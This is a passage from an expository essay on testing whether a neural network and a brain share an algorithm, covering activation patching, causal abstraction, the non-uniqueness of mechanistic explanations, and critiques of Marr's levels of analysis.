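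The system is a small neural network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units compare the first pair by computing max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Two more units do the same for the second pair. If *p* is the sum of the first two units and *q* is the sum of the other two, the rest of the network computes

output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

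and an output of 0 means "yes".

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The network's correct answers don't show that it uses the model's procedure. An experimenter can test whether it does by changing its hidden units. Suppose the network receives 1 and 1 as the first pair and 1 and 0 as the second, so it answers "no". The experimenter overwrites the first two hidden units with the values they would have had for a mismatched pair, leaving the inputs unchanged. This changes *p* from 0 to 1, and the answer becomes "yes". Changing the model's first variable from "same" to "different" has the same effect. This method is called activation patching, and the network's answer matches the model's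 for every swap of this kind.

A different procedure for the same task shows why the intervention is necessary. Like the model, it records whether the first pair matches, but it never uses that record because it works out the answer directly from all four inputs. It always gives the same answers as the model, and someone who only observed it would find the same information about the first pair. But changing the record doesn't affect the answer. Being able to read information from a brain or a network therefore doesn't show that the system uses it, which limits what researchers can conclude when a head's outputs predict brain activity.

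### One model for two systems

A correspondence requires two mappings, one from each system to the same simple model, and both must hold under interventions. One example is the division that softmax shares with the normalization model. In the simple model, each candidate's share is its strength divided by the total, so three candidates with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 have shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Doubling the second strength changes the shares to 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. The first and third shares both fall, but the first is still six times the third.

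In an attention head, the candidates are tokens, and adding log 2 to the second token's score doubles its strength. In visual cortex, they could be three groups of V4 neurons that respond to three different stimuli and share a pool. An experimenter could raise the second group's gain by stimulating the matching part of the frontal eye field. The constant σ makes all the responses smaller but doesn't affect the ratio between the first and third groups. If cortex instead subtracted 0.05 from both, their responses would fall from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.05, and the ratio would rise from 6 to 11.

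If both systems kept the ratio constant, that would be better evidence that they share a step than the similarity of their equations is. But it would be evidence only that they share the division, because this simple model leaves out the values that an attention head moves between tokens.

### How flexible a mapping can be

The small network is easy to map because someone chose its weights by hand. Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they couldn't match the model's variables to separate sets of neurons. They could match them to weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, which they found by rotating the space of the layer's activity.

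The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated mappings than rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the mapping, any network that solves a task can be mapped to any algorithm for that task. The proof requires a few conditions that are plausible for real networks, such as that no layer loses information about the input.

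The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. One test text introduces Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. With a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly under interventions. The mapping was a neural network, so it could supply structure that the language model lacked.

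Sutter and colleagues measured the mapping's success on examples left out of its training, so testing it on new examples didn't reveal the problem. Allowing only linear mappings does prevent the general result, and in the mango task linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and some networks don't. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what training produced.

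### Several explanations for one network

Limiting the mappings doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or". Several procedures can compute this function. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

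The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In one, they searched for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, then labelled the neurons in each part with logical operations. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent labellings each. In the other, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. Both algorithms matched the network's responses perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

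Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled parts rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more operations at once reduced this number, until there were about four operations. This offers some hope for brains and language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues tested only simple logical operations and couldn't search a large model in the same way.

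This weakens any claim that a brain and a network share an algorithm. If each system has hundreds of valid descriptions, a researcher who looks for one in common has a good chance of finding it, even if most of the descriptions differ. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the options to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it has one more component than a completely different one.

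Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a description can be good enough without identifying one true set of variables, if it preserves every distinction that an analyst can produce by manipulating the system. Such a description works well for someone who wants to control a network. It also works for comparing the network with a brain, as long as the claim is only that the two respond alike to the manipulations researchers tried. To claim that they follow the same procedure, researchers also have to rule out other procedures that would produce the same responses.

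More thorough interventions can reduce the number of candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which intervening on single components left only one explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways to judge an explanation, using ten simulated systems whose correct explanations were known. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Only causal measures reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones, and only when they also disturbed the parts that an explanation left out. The measure that Sutter and colleagues had used missed subtle errors in four of six tests.

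An explanation that leaves out part of a system implies that the part doesn't matter, and that implication needs its own test. For example, silencing the superior colliculus disrupts attentive behaviour even though attention still strengthens responses in visual cortex. An account of attention based only on those stronger responses would treat the colliculus as irrelevant, and recording from visual cortex alone would not have revealed the mistake.

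For most of the simulated systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation, but rare errors take longer to find. One wrong explanation of a program that ranks the numbers in a list failed only when the first number was the smallest. Detecting the error reliably took about 2.5 interventions per item, or 25 for a list of ten. Researchers can run thousands of interventions on a network in an afternoon but far fewer on a monkey, so rare differences are much harder to detect in the monkey.

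### Objections to Marr's framework

These problems concern how to apply Marr's levels, but other critics object to the levels themselves or to the order in which Marr wanted researchers to study them.

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, proposes starting at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. Marr's followers often explain behaviour as the best solution to some problem. When people don't behave as predicted, the theorist can revise the assumptions about their goals or surroundings until the behaviour looks optimal again. An algorithmic theory commits itself to particular representations and steps, so researchers can compare it with both ideal solutions at the computational level and brain data at the implementation level. In one of Love's examples, researchers fitted a model of how people learn categories to their choices, then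 used its internal values to predict activity in the medial temporal lobe on each trial. Researchers could study attention the same way by fitting two procedures to people's responses in a cueing task, one that multiplies the evidence and one that adds a fixed bonus. They could then check which procedure's internal values better predict activity in visual cortex.

Love also presents the opposing view, held by John Anderson and by Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, that many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and that without an account of the problem they solve, the mind looks like a collection of arbitrary mechanisms. Love's criticism applies only partly to cueing experiments, because the experimenter decides how often the cue is right, which fixes the ideal weights. When monkeys and bees relied on a cue less than the ideal observer would, their behaviour couldn't count as optimal unless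 the theory's assumptions changed. The criticism is more serious when applied to someone looking around a room, whose goals nobody has specified.

Pillow objects that Marr treats the computational level as superior and as the place to start. Researchers discovered grid cells and the replay of past activity in the hippocampus by collecting data, without a theory of the problem to guide them. Pillow admits that starting with the problem can work when the problem is simple. For example, Jeffress proposed in 1948 that the brain locates sounds by using delay lines to compare their arrival times at the two ears, decades before anyone found such a circuit.

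Collecting data first also has risks. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and failed to work out how it was organized. In any case, this objection is to Marr's advice on making discoveries, not to using the levels to sort claims.

Neural networks also seem to blur the boundaries between levels. In *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) observe that the line between the computational and algorithmic levels blurred as computer vision came to rely on neural networks. Earlier researchers could state the problem of perceiving depth from two eyes, then write an algorithm to solve it. A network trained on examples may itself be the only full statement of the function it computes. Researchers can restore the distinction by designing tasks whose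 right answers they can calculate independently, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they tested transformers against exact Bayesian predictions.

A related objection applies to the lower two levels. Pillow cites Corey Maley's argument that in analogue computation, the algorithm and the implementation are one level. Shunting inhibition is a possible example in the brain, since the division follows directly from Ohm's law without a separate program. But synapses that weaken with use can produce nearly the same division, so we can still describe the procedure without specifying the mechanism. The problem is also less serious for artificial networks, because the same trained weights produce almost the same outputs on different chips.

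Pillow adds, correctly, that one could assign a recurrent neural network to any of the three levels, but the levels apply more naturally to claims about a network than to the network itself. "It adds up velocity to track position" is a computational claim, and "these units hold the running total" is closer to an implementational one. He and colleagues argue that findings at one level also limit what is plausible at the others, and that a conflict between levels is a reason to investigate further. For example, cortex settles competitions quickly, which makes Ellwood's slow matching of spike trains less plausible.

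### Conditions for a correspondence

No single test can establish a correspondence, but the problems above suggest what a convincing claim would need:

1. **State the level and the units.** If the claim is about algorithms, it should also specify whether "algorithm" means the training procedure, the forward pass or the learned procedure.
2. **Give a description that could be false.** "Favours some inputs" applies to almost any network. "Divides each response by a shared total" is false of a system that subtracts the same amount from each response.
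3. **Limit the mapping in advance.** Researchers should choose the kind of mapping before the deciding test, justify it, and try the same search on a control, such as an untrained network or one without attention.
4. **Intervene on both systems.** The same change in the description should have the expected effect in the brain and in the network. The tests should include parts that the description leaves out.
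5. **Compare it with a specific rival.** The most useful tests are those in which the rival makes a different prediction, including about mistakes. Yuille and Kersten mention that people can fail to see a gorilla when they are attending to something else, a mistake they would not expect from a computer vision system. A shared account of selection would have to explain that difference.
6. **Explain why each system computes the function.** This applies to claims at the computational level, because two systems can compute the same function for different reasons.
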